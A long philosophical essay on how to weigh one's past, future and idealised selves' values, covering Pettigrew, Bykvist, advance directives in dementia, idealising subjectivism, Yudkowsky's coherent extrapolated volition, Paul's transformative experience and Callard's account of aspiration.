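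Pettigrew thinks that the sacrifices our past selves made can give us a reason to give weight to their values. He compares this to what we owe other people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school, and set aside her own painting and country walks to teach Roshni, whom she wanted to go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni leans slightly against going, but she goes because of what her grandmother wanted and gave up. Few people would call this a bad reason. Blandine is in a similar position towards her own past self. For years she wanted to be a musician, and she gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she would have other skills to live on. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place, which she earned through those years of work. Pettigrew thinks that she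 may give some weight to her earlier values, and that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves are obliged to give some weight to those selves' values.

Unlike Roshni's grandmother, Blandine gave up her wish. Pettigrew answers that if a person is a group of selves, the Blandine who practised never gave up her wish either. She still wanted to be a musician when she ceased to exist and a different self took her place. But if there is only one Blandine, she owes the debt to herself, and people can normally cancel debts owed to them. She may be sad about the music, but it's hard to see who could complain if she chose physics.

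Even readers who accept the averages may find them of limited help. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the theory puts almost no rational constraint on the weights except that they add up to 1. Ruth could reach either answer by adjusting them. Pettigrew does suggest giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. In a case that recalls Parfit's young Russian nobleman, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. His present self is closest, so the money goes to charity. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so by the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable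 for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory permits this but does not require it.

### When the choice changes the chooser

Ruth's later scores depend on which life she chooses, and this is a problem when a choice shapes the values by which a person will judge it. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. Conservation work would not change her values, so she would still give it 5. Police work would teach her to value conformity more, and she would then give the police job 10. If she ignores her past and gives weight *w* to her present self and 1 − *w* to her future self, the police job scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation scores 5. The police job wins whenever *w* is less than 5/7.

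The worry is that an option could win because choosing it would make the person value it highly. If police training left Aneri so devoted that she scored the job at 100, it would win even if her future self had only a twentieth of the weight. Pettigrew can reply that she may give less weight to a future self whose values are very distant from her own. But the result would then depend mostly on the weights, which the theory leaves open.

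Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person deciding whether to marry who will regret either choice. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short and wish he were single. If he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will wish he were married. His later preferences depend on which option he takes, so they offer no fixed standard for deciding which life is better for him.

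Someone who learned that he would not enjoy being married might stop wanting to marry. Bykvist agrees that better information has this effect if the desire is conditional on its own persistence. But a person who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not he will like it, and no amount of information guarantees that his single self and his married self would agree.

Bykvist's own solution is to ask each possible self only about the life that self would be leading. Suppose a man would give marriage −2 and single life 0 if he were married, but marriage 8 and single life 6 if he were single. As a single man he would prefer marriage, but Bykvist disregards that preference because it rests on his score for a life he isn't leading. Bykvist instead compares the −2 the man would give marriage if married with the 6 he would give single life if single, so on his view the man is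 better off single.

This seems right for the bachelor, who is wrong about how much he would like being married. It is more doubtful for Faith, because on Bykvist's test neither life would be better than the other if she would be equally pleased with each. Bykvist also assumes, for simplicity, that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, and he says that his theory does not deal with conflicts over time. It therefore does not cover what Ruth owes to the woman she was at twenty.

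Both Bykvist and Pettigrew have to compare the strength of one self's attitudes with that of another's. This is hard because utilities, like temperatures, have no natural scale. A standard way to measure them is to assign numbers to the outcomes a person likes most and least, then find which gamble between those two she considers exactly as good as each of the remaining outcomes. This method shows how her own desires compare with one another, but not whether an 8 from Ruth at twenty means the same as an 8 from Ruth now.

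The averages depend on how each self's scores are scaled. Doubling Ruth's scores at twenty to 16 and 4 would represent her preferences equally well. But with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, A's average would then be higher than the other option's, at 6.9 to 5.9, whereas with the original scores it was lower, at 5.3 to 5.5. Pettigrew compares the mistake of combining scores from different scales to averaging the Earth's temperature using Celsius readings for one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings for the other.

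The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to compare outcomes for different people on one scale. Someone who knows two friends well could imagine being each of them and judge whether it is better to be the first with one outcome or the second with another. Ruth might do the same with her own past and future selves. Pettigrew doubts that people can always do this, and he notes that L. A. Paul thinks it is impossible for transformative experiences such as becoming a parent. He rejects all the standard solutions but thinks something close to one of them will work. In the meantime, everyday comparisons help a little. Ruth can probably tell that she cares about music more than she ever cared about stamps, even if she cannot say how much more.

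### Dementia and advance directives

Pettigrew discusses a deathbed case that Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has taken pride in facing death without religion, but when he is dying he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people think he should not send for one, which suggests that his past values still count. But Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his old values and fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values have changed.

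People with dementia often fit neither description. They have not reconsidered their earlier values, and they may not be tempted to betray them, because they may no longer remember them. Other people have to decide how much those values count. Some patients have left an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves.

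Ronald Dworkin defended such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that she had signed, before her illness, a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening condition if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to give her antibiotics.

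Dworkin thought the directive had authority. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her critical interests are the ones she formed earlier. He also held that autonomy means shaping one's life by one's own values. Margo can no longer do this, so the decision she made while she was able to do it still stands. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but he thought treating her would violate her autonomy.

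Parfit's distinctions give Dworkin some support. Margo's wish was not conditional on her continuing to have it, since she made it for a time when she no longer would. She also lost it without changing her mind, as people lose their desires when they die.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the healthy person too much power over the sick one. She doubted that most people have as clear a plan for their whole lives as Dworkin assumed. People also sign directives knowing little about what dementia is like, and may expect a misery that Margo does not feel. A competent patient can revise her decision if she learns more, but Margo cannot. Dresser thought the state may reasonably protect Margo's current interests, and she took seriously the possibility that Margo is no longer the person who signed.

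Agnieszka Jaworska shared Dworkin's concern with autonomy but argued in 1999 that he had set the standard for it too high. In her view, an autonomous person must be able to value things, which means thinking them good or right and not merely wanting them, but does not need a view of her life as a whole. Jaworska pointed to patients such as Dr B, who took pride in helping with a research project and was dismissive of the games at his day centre. She thought carers should respect the present values of patients who can still value things and help them act on those values, even against their earlier wishes. Her argument protects many people in the earlier stages of dementia but does less for Margo, who may enjoy her days without valuing anything in this sense.

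Jennifer Hawkins defends patients like Margo on different grounds. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), she examines and rejects three ways of arguing from a patient's past desires that it would be best for her to die. The most interesting relies on the idea that how good a life is depends partly on its overall shape, so contented but confused years at the end could spoil it. If Hawkins is right, nobody can justify withholding antibiotics from Margo by saying it is for her own good.

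Dworkin's argument from autonomy could survive this, because competent adults may refuse treatment that would be good for them. But those adults still hold the values behind their refusal when they bear its consequences, and Margo does not. Pettigrew's averages are little help here, since measuring how strongly Margo wants to live would require her to compare gambles, which she could hardly do. Someone writing a directive today could at least say whether she wants it followed even if she turns out to be happy. This would answer Dresser's worry that people sign because they expect to be miserable, though a doctor would still have to withhold antibiotics from a happy patient.

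## The values of an idealised self

Neither Ruth at twenty nor a healthy person signing an advance directive knows much about the life she is deciding on. Many philosophers have turned for guidance to a self who knows far more, though she may never exist. On their view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an improved version of her would value it, or would want her actual self to value it. The improved version might have full information, a more vivid imagination or clearer reasoning, or she might have reflected for longer.

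The word "because" separates this view, often called idealising subjectivism, from a belief in values that are independent of anyone's attitudes. Someone with that belief could agree that a fully informed Ruth would see the worth of music, but would treat her reaction only as good evidence of that worth. Idealising subjectivism holds that the informed Ruth's reaction makes music valuable for the actual Ruth. It is a view about what gives values authority over her, rather than what makes them her own.

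### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Brandt, who thought people could ignore their past wants, proposed in the same book that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this therapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire. She uses the best evidence available in her day. Nobody praises or scolds her, and she avoids evaluative language. Brandt expected this to make some desires fade, much as a fear fades when someone repeatedly faces what he fears and comes to no harm.

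Desires that depend on false beliefs are obvious candidates to fail Brandt's test. He was also suspicious of desires that people absorb from parents or neighbours without experiencing what is desired, desires formed by generalising from an untypical case, and exaggerated desires caused by early deprivation. Someone who grew up short of money, for example, may still want far more of it than he can use. If Ruth's sense of duty to her home town came mostly from her father's disapproval, the therapy might weaken it. Her love of singing would pass the test if it survived everything she could learn about the hymns and the smiling congregation.

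The test has awkward results. Brandt accepted that a desire could count as rational merely because childhood conditioning had made it too strong for any facts to change. The test can also count desires that seem sensible as irrational, because vivid awareness of the facts can destroy them. Allan Gibbard observed that dwelling on what people's innards are like might put him off eating in company, but that would not make it irrational to have friends to dinner.

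Peter Railton's 1986 version replaces the therapy with an adviser. Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels wretched. He longs for a glass of milk, which would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and so, for Railton, drinking them is in Lonnie's interest.

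Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two are in different situations. Lonnie may have good reason to see a doctor to find out what is wrong with him, but Lonnie-Plus already knows. Michael Smith later made the same point with a variant of Watson's squash player. A perfectly calm version of the loser would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual loser is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went near him, so a sensible adviser would tell him to leave the court.

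These theories appeal mainly because they allow people to be wrong about what is valuable for them without positing values that exist apart from anyone's attitudes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has long treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess, gives examples that seem to support it. A woman is passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she realised it came from wanting to impress a friend. A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Both seem to be making a mistake, and the theory explains this by how they themselves would react if they realised or imagined these things.

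The theory gives no grounds for criticising a fully informed and consistent person who wants others to suffer, if no improvement would change his mind. Most defenders accept this drawback because they do not think anything in the universe could prove him wrong.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He wanted a goal for an AI much more capable than people, and he thought its programmers should not simply write in their own moral principles, which might be wrong. In a later account he imagines the ancient Greeks facing the same task and telling the machine to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

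Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people.

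The clause about being the person one wishes one were can overrule what someone plainly intends. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition if Fred would be horrified by his plan once the hatred had faded.

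Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but extrapolating far enough could produce wishes he would not understand.

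Extrapolated volitions cohere where many agree strongly and clearly and few strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement before steering people into a particular future than before ruling one out. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but not filling everyone's life with it.

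Before he published the paper, Yudkowsky added a note calling it obsolete. He had confused an initial procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he now thought the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the description. He kept the central idea, though some readers have taken the note as a repudiation. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents it as the ideal goal for an advanced AI if its makers can be extremely confident of giving it a very complicated goal correctly, but does not recommend it for the first such AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says more bluntly that nobody could teach a system anything so strange and complicated on the first try.

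He has also said that if people's volitions fail to cohere on something, such as pizza toppings, the AI should leave it alone. But if the calculation found that people didn't even agree that they would rather not die, he would conclude that somebody had defined extrapolation badly.

One proposal for combining people's volitions has their representatives bargain, with a randomly chosen dictator taking over if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as the best future would be good. If the best future scores 1, the random dictator is worth at most (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything. In 2023 Yudkowsky conceded to Thomas Cederborg that this was more than enough reason to reject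 the random dictator as a starting point.

An AI that acts on people's extrapolated volitions also needs a rule for whose volitions to include. Yudkowsky proposes including everyone now alive, as a simple boundary that people could accept in advance. A reader of Arbital replied that others could argue just as well for weighting people by their present influence, or for counting the dead. Someone would have to choose the rule before the AI extrapolated anyone's volition.

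### Could one mind compare all those lives?

Ruth's adviser would need to know what fifty years of country practice, fifty years of music, and every other life open to her would be like for Ruth. Reading about these lives would not be enough, because how each one feels from the inside is part of what matters. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that a single mind could hold and compare all this.

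Sobel considered letting the adviser live the lives one after another, but each life would affect how she experienced the next. Someone who has already lived in a modern city cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting another and recovered all her memories at the end, she would remember loving music by a musician's standards and finding it trivial by a doctor's. It is unclear which standards she should then use to compare the two lives. Sobel also doubted that someone who recovered the memories of so many lives at once would be a sound judge.

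Rosati objects that an adviser's own character may limit what she can know about Ruth's possible lives. A bold performer and a timid one can play the same concert and experience it quite differently. To know what the stage is like for a bold Ruth, the adviser may have to be bold herself, and to know what it is like for Ruth as she is, she may have to be cautious, but she cannot be both at once. If the adviser had some third character, Ruth could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone unlike her should count, and such an adviser might not even be Ruth.

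The best reply is that the comparison doesn't have to be complete. A contributor to *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's argument, imagines two people who live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being attacked by angry baboons. Alice clearly has the better life. Defenders of idealisation can add that several versions of Ruth might each sample some of the lives and then vote or bargain, so that no single mind has to hold everything, but this requires rules for the voting. The easy comparison between Alice and Bob also doesn't settle harder ones, such as Ruth's choice between two worthwhile careers.

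Sobel also worried that the adviser might want her actual self dead. After living a much richer life, the adviser might see Ruth's life as people see a life with severe brain damage. A reader of Arbital suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see Ruth as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how Ruth could improve her situation. This suggestion is sensible, but it leaves open how much time is enough, and Sobel's worry returns as that time gets longer.

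### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

David Enoch (2005) asked why a subjectivist should consult an improved self. People who want to know the time prefer to ask someone with good eyesight and a reliable watch, because that person is more likely to get it right, and the time does not depend on the answer. A subjectivist cannot give this reason for consulting the informed Ruth, because on the subjectivist's theory her reaction creates the value, so there is nothing for her to get right.

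He could say that idealising gives more believable results, as it does for Lonnie. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc. If values depend on what people care about, setting aside what they actually care about needs a justification, and avoiding counterexamples is a weak one.

Sobel, who later defended subjectivism, offered a better reason for the idealised self to be informed. People want things because of what they take those things to be. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Telling him it is petrol does not replace his values with those of a superior being, because he never wanted to drink petrol. Subjectivists therefore have their own reason to include information, since it shows people whether the thing in front of them is what they care about.

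Dorsey, who defended the claims of past selves, argues that both Enoch's side and its opponents overlook how differently idealisation can function. He thinks subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

The reply about petrol works well for mistakes of fact, but most theorists want an idealised self who is also calm, imaginative, consistent or kind. Carlsmith notes that nearly all the cases that make the theory attractive require more than correcting factual mistakes. Ruth could know every relevant fact about medicine and music and still want both.

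### Galaxy Joe

Even full information would change a person greatly. Carlsmith thinks that a being who had it would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls his own imagined version "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines in immensely complicated patterns. The machines are computing something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

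Joe can create this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies appeal to him, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculously serious mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so the fact that he would agree does not show that he should trust the process.

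If programmers had written "make paperclips" in one part of a simple robot's code, they could add to its knowledge and check that the instruction had not changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. Their desires, principles and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealising is meant to turn them into a coherent set of values. So there is no earlier list of Joe's true values to compare with galaxy Joe's.

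The same problem arises with ordinary influences. Suppose an altruist learns that reading a novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. She might distrust any method of persuasion that would work equally well for any conclusion, but people's love for their families is somewhat similar, since they would have loved a different family if they had grown up in one. The novel also might not be such a method, because it might persuade her through what it says.

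### Three ways to choose the procedure

Someone therefore has to decide which procedures count as improvements. Carlsmith considers deciding this by the facts alone, by the person's actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if idealised.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that the facts alone could justify. Someone who had it would know everything the world could teach her, so the chance of learning something new could not be a reason to hesitate. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doubts that it goes far enough. If imperfect knowledge cannot tell Ruth what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how perfect knowledge could. It is also unclear whether knowing more gives an idealised version of a creature any authority. For example, an owner deciding whether to put down a sick dog is unlikely to ask what the dog would want if it knew everything.

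Full information may also fail to give a single answer, because the order in which a person learns things could matter. Suppose two advisers each design a programme of reflection for Ruth. Both want her to face how her parents instilled her sense of duty, including the frightening things her mother said, and to imagine in complete detail a year of looking after patients in her home town.

One adviser starts with her childhood. Ruth sees how much of her sense of duty was fear, and the sense of duty fades. When she imagines the year in the town, she feels sorry for the patients but thinks of them as people whom some other doctor could treat. She chooses music. The other adviser starts with the patients. Ruth gets to know them and comes to feel she should go home for their sake. When she later learns what her mother did, she is angry, but her reason for going no longer has much to do with her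 mother. She chooses medicine.

Both programmes are reasonable, and they give Ruth the same information in different orders. No further fact about the town or her childhood would show which order was right, because she learns all of those facts either way. Brandt and Railton could both accept that she was well informed, but she would still have two idealised selves who disagreed about what she should do.

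Ruth could instead use whichever procedure she now favours. That sounds subjectivist, and Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were is similar. Carlsmith objects that Ruth may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about her career, and that her answer might depend on her mood or on what she had just read. He also objects that the proposal lets her attitudes about procedures overrule all her other attitudes, though they are only more attitudes. This resembles Watson's complaint about Frankfurt's higher-order desires.

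Carlsmith's other objection is that, on this view, Ruth could not be wrong about the procedure itself. Yet people sometimes doubt a method because of its results. If Ruth learned that her favourite way of reflecting would end her affection for her brother, she might reasonably decide that the method was flawed. And some people would happily adopt a procedure that preserved their present opinions and kept out all new evidence.

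Appealing to the idealising procedure such people would choose if they were better informed, or otherwise idealised, is circular, because someone must already have decided how to idealise them. Carlsmith compares it to adopting whichever voting system would win under the best voting system. It would not help to require only that the resulting self approve of the procedure, since almost any procedure could meet that requirement. Ruth would approve of starting with her childhood if that led her to choose music, and of starting with the patients if that led her to choose medicine.

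However many checks an idealisation procedure includes, more could be added. Suppose what is valuable for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with other copies examining every step. A hundred copies and a billion years would seem safer. This matters for a theory on which the outcome defines what is valuable, since any stopping point could leave in a mistake that a longer process would have removed. It hardly matters to someone using the procedure as a rough guide, because he can stop when he runs out of time.

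### Convergence and its limits

A defender can hope that all reasonable procedures would eventually produce the same values. If they don't, the defender can accept some vagueness, an option Carlsmith takes seriously. Few of anyone's idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes even if the selves disagreed about much else. Ruth's two idealised selves might agree that she should not let her medical degree lapse before she has decided. She could also improve herself in small steps, endorsing each one before taking the next, which Carlsmith thinks is reasonable.

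Some people go further and argue that a person loses nothing by betting that different procedures for idealising her values will converge. If the procedures agree, she gains by following them, and if they disagree, all the outcomes are equally good. This is plausible for someone with few convictions, but much less so for someone who already cares deeply about something, because she could give it up for the result of a procedure with no special authority.

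### Deciding whom to heed

Carlsmith's last objection would remain even if every idealising procedure gave the same result. He thinks many idealising subjectivists see value much as their opponents do, as something already settled that a person has to discover. They are passive, in a sense he adapts from the philosopher Ruth Chang, because they treat every choice as an attempt to match a standard that lies elsewhere.

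He asks what would happen if such a person actually became ideal. Suppose she should do whatever she would do with full information, and one day she has it. Under the theory, she should now do whatever she would do in the position she is already in, so she has no better-informed self to consult. She can escape this circle by simply choosing, but then at least one of her choices does not copy an answer that already existed.

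Defenders of the theory can best reply by basing it on something that arises without a decision, such as desire. Carlsmith accepts that this avoids the circle, but he denies that a person has to accept what her idealised self would want. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him had led to it. Even if the friend would become such a person under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

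This makes the theory less like a substitute for independent values and more like existentialism, on which people partly create themselves by choosing. Idealisation was attractive because it explained how people can be wrong about what is valuable for them, but a choice that creates its own standard seems unable to be wrong. Such a choice may also look arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer, though he points out that the choice need not be like picking between two identical tins of soup, since the person may care very much which option she chooses.

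He still finds imaginary selves useful as advisers. He sometimes pictures a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time, see other people's lives clearly and watch what would follow from each of his choices. He trusts this ghost partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. If it built a civilisation of ghosts that grew steadily stranger, he would still wish them well, but he would become less sure that he should follow their advice.

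Ruth could treat her two idealised selves the same way. The one who chose music can tell her how much of her sense of duty was fear, and the one who chose medicine can tell her what the patients came to mean to her. On Carlsmith's view, she can learn from both, but she has to decide for herself how far to follow either.

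## The person one is trying to become

Neither of the idealised Ruths will ever exist. If Ruth goes into music, though, there will probably be a real woman of fifty who lives with that decision and judges it by her own values, some of which Ruth doesn't have yet. Pettigrew would give that woman's values some weight in the decision. But Ruth may also want to become that woman, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to acquire a value they don't already hold.

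In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard adapts a puzzle from Galen Strawson. Suppose Ruth tries to give herself a new value. If it follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and the value isn't new. If it doesn't follow from them, nothing she cares about gives her a reason to adopt it, so adopting it looks arbitrary and the change is not her own doing.

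Many deliberate changes fit the first description. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, recalls visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian. She came to think that a good guest should enjoy what her hosts cook, so she set out to like meat. She calls this self-cultivation because the change served hospitality, which she already valued. Ruth would be doing the same if she took breathing lessons to sing hymns better.

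Acquiring a new value takes more than changing an opinion. Callard follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, for whom valuing something means believing it good, responding to it emotionally, thinking it gives one reasons to act, and considering these responses warranted. Ruth could therefore become convinced in an afternoon that a kind of music is great and still not value it.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

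The best-known case of choosing new values blindly comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, in which you have the chance to become a vampire. As Paul tells it on the Oxford University Press blog, all your friends have already accepted, and they say they would never go back. Their lives have a purpose they lacked before, but they can't explain it to a mere human.

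According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without it, and also alters her core preferences or her goals in life. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the former. Having a first child is Paul's main real-life example of an experience that does both.

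Both changes cause trouble for the usual method of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose Ruth puts her chance of making a living from music at 0.6. Then

*EV*(music) = 0.6 × *V*(success) + 0.4 × *V*(failure)

She may have good evidence for the 0.6. But *V*(success) depends partly on what a working musician's life is like, and she has never lived one. Even if she could assign it a value, success might change what she wants and therefore that value. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul did, thought the chooser stands between two personalities with different standards of rationality, and that siding with either would be arbitrary.

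Several critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know. Harman points out that someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about being a parent. Ruth could likewise get some evidence by singing in a band at weekends for a year. Paul replies that a person who learned enough this way has already had the transformative experience, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply keeps Paul's definition intact, but leaves open how many real decisions meet it.

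Other critics think Ruth can put a value on a life without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, although nobody can describe it, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Paul answers that in a decision this personal, an authentic chooser has to assign the value herself rather than take it from other people's reports.

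Other people's reports are also hard for Ruth to apply to herself. Suppose half of the doctors who left medicine for music say they are glad. Moss's work on probabilistic knowledge suggests that Ruth knows her own chance of being glad is one half only if she can rule out that she belongs to a group with a different rate, such as those who changed careers after forty. McKinnon's example avoids this problem. Some people considering a gender transition are so depressed that they can rationally choose it without knowing what it will be like, because the alternative is terrible. Ruth's present life is not terrible, so she can't justify her choice that way.

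Paul proposes that a person can choose a new life to discover who she will become. Ruth can't compare the two lives from the inside, but she can ask whether she wants to make the discovery, and if she doesn't, she can reasonably stay as she is. Callard describes this as a preference for having new preferences, and objects that it is promiscuous, since the same reason would favour having a child and emigrating. It would also favour both of Ruth's options, because she has never been a country doctor or made her living from music. Paul could say that Ruth may want one discovery more than the other. But then something about the life she prefers must already attract her, which is a more specific reason than curiosity about herself.

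### Learning to love difficult songs

Callard builds her account on attractions of this kind, which often begin long before any decision. In *Aspiration*, a review of her book, Thomason explains that for Callard people become parents gradually. They imagine having children, spend time with other people's children and read about parenthood, in fits and starts. The moment when they say "let's go for it" is only one part of this longer change. Callard calls this process aspiration when a person is working to acquire a value for its own sake and does not yet fully understand it.

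Ruth already loves music, so she would have to learn a kind of music she doesn't love. Suppose she enrols at a conservatoire, and her teacher sets her some songs by Schoenberg. Ruth grew up on hymns, and the songs sound harsh and shapeless to her. Once or twice, though, while watching her teacher listen, she has sensed something in them that she can't follow. She practises partly because she has an exam on Friday and partly because of what she sensed in the songs.

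Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes Callard's example of two kinds of student in a music appreciation class. One wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. The other wants the grade too, but she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony.

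Callard says that the second student acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a later and better reason. For Ruth, this reason has two sides: the exam, which appeals to her as she is now, and the value of the songs, which would be enough to move the person she is trying to become. She needs to mention both to explain herself accurately, because citing only the songs would claim a love she does not have, and citing only the exam would make her sound like the student who would gladly skip the songs. Callard denies that Ruth simply has two separate reasons, because someone who had both would already love Schoenberg and would not need lessons in how to love him.

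To solve the puzzle, Callard reverses the direction of dependence. Ruth's values while she is learning depend on the values of the person she is trying to become. She looks up to that person rather than designing her. Similarly, a beginner's sentences are attempts at French, and fluent French determines what counts as a mistake in them, even though she cannot yet speak it. At forty Ruth might think she sang her first Schoenberg well, then play the recording at fifty and notice that she rushed the song's most important phrase. On Callard's view the later judgement sets the standard, because Ruth now has the understanding she was working towards.

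But someone may never become the later self she is aiming for. In her early twenties Callard began a doctorate in classics at Berkeley. She worked through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She now calls her career as a classicist brief and doomed. She never became the classicist who could have judged these efforts, yet some of them surely brought her closer than others to seeing what was good about the texts. The standard therefore seems to come from the person she was trying to be, even though she did not become her. This makes Callard's future self more like an idealised self than it first appears, though a much more modest one. Ruth need not imagine a being with full information, because her teacher already hears what she is trying to hear.

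### Whether aspiration needs its own kind of reason

Katsafanas accepts that people work at acquiring values but doubts that they need a new kind of reason to do it. He once detested running but set out to enjoy it, because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he got fitter, running hurt less, and he found new things to like, such as control over his own fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage. Callard argues that a weak desire can explain attempts to satisfy it but not attempts to strengthen it. Katsafanas answers that people hardly ever act on only one desire, and that his other desires explain why he wanted to strengthen his desire to run.

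He also thinks that reasons with two inseparable parts are common and not mysterious. A good athlete wants to win, and wants opponents who might beat him. Each wish shapes the other, so the athlete wouldn't be satisfied by handicapping himself just to make the game harder, or by beating children.

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Ben Wolfson (2024) objects that Callard first credits aspirants with a partial grasp of a value and then reasons as if they had none. The far face of a proleptic reason stands in for an understanding that Ruth will have later, but she already has what she half heard in the lesson. She can say that the songs intrigue her and that she wants to know what her teacher gets out of them, and Wolfson finds nothing puzzling or inadequate in that answer. He complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing itself, whereas people usually learn that skiing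 is enjoyable by skiing and starting to enjoy it.

Callard had anticipated part of this in 2017. She wrote that a critic will say her early liking for classics explains her progress just as hospitality explains her eating meat. She replied that an aspirant stands on her early liking as someone stands in swamp mud while reaching for firmer ground. She admitted that this metaphor needs an argument, and offered the example of a liberal arts education. Students would be like well-informed shoppers if they knew exactly what they wanted from it, but they go to college partly to learn what is worth wanting. Most are also unlike small children, because their teachers don't decide for them. The example is good evidence that people can help to change their values before they fully see the point of the change. It does not establish that there are proleptic reasons, because Katsafanas and Wolfson could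 describe the same students as curious.

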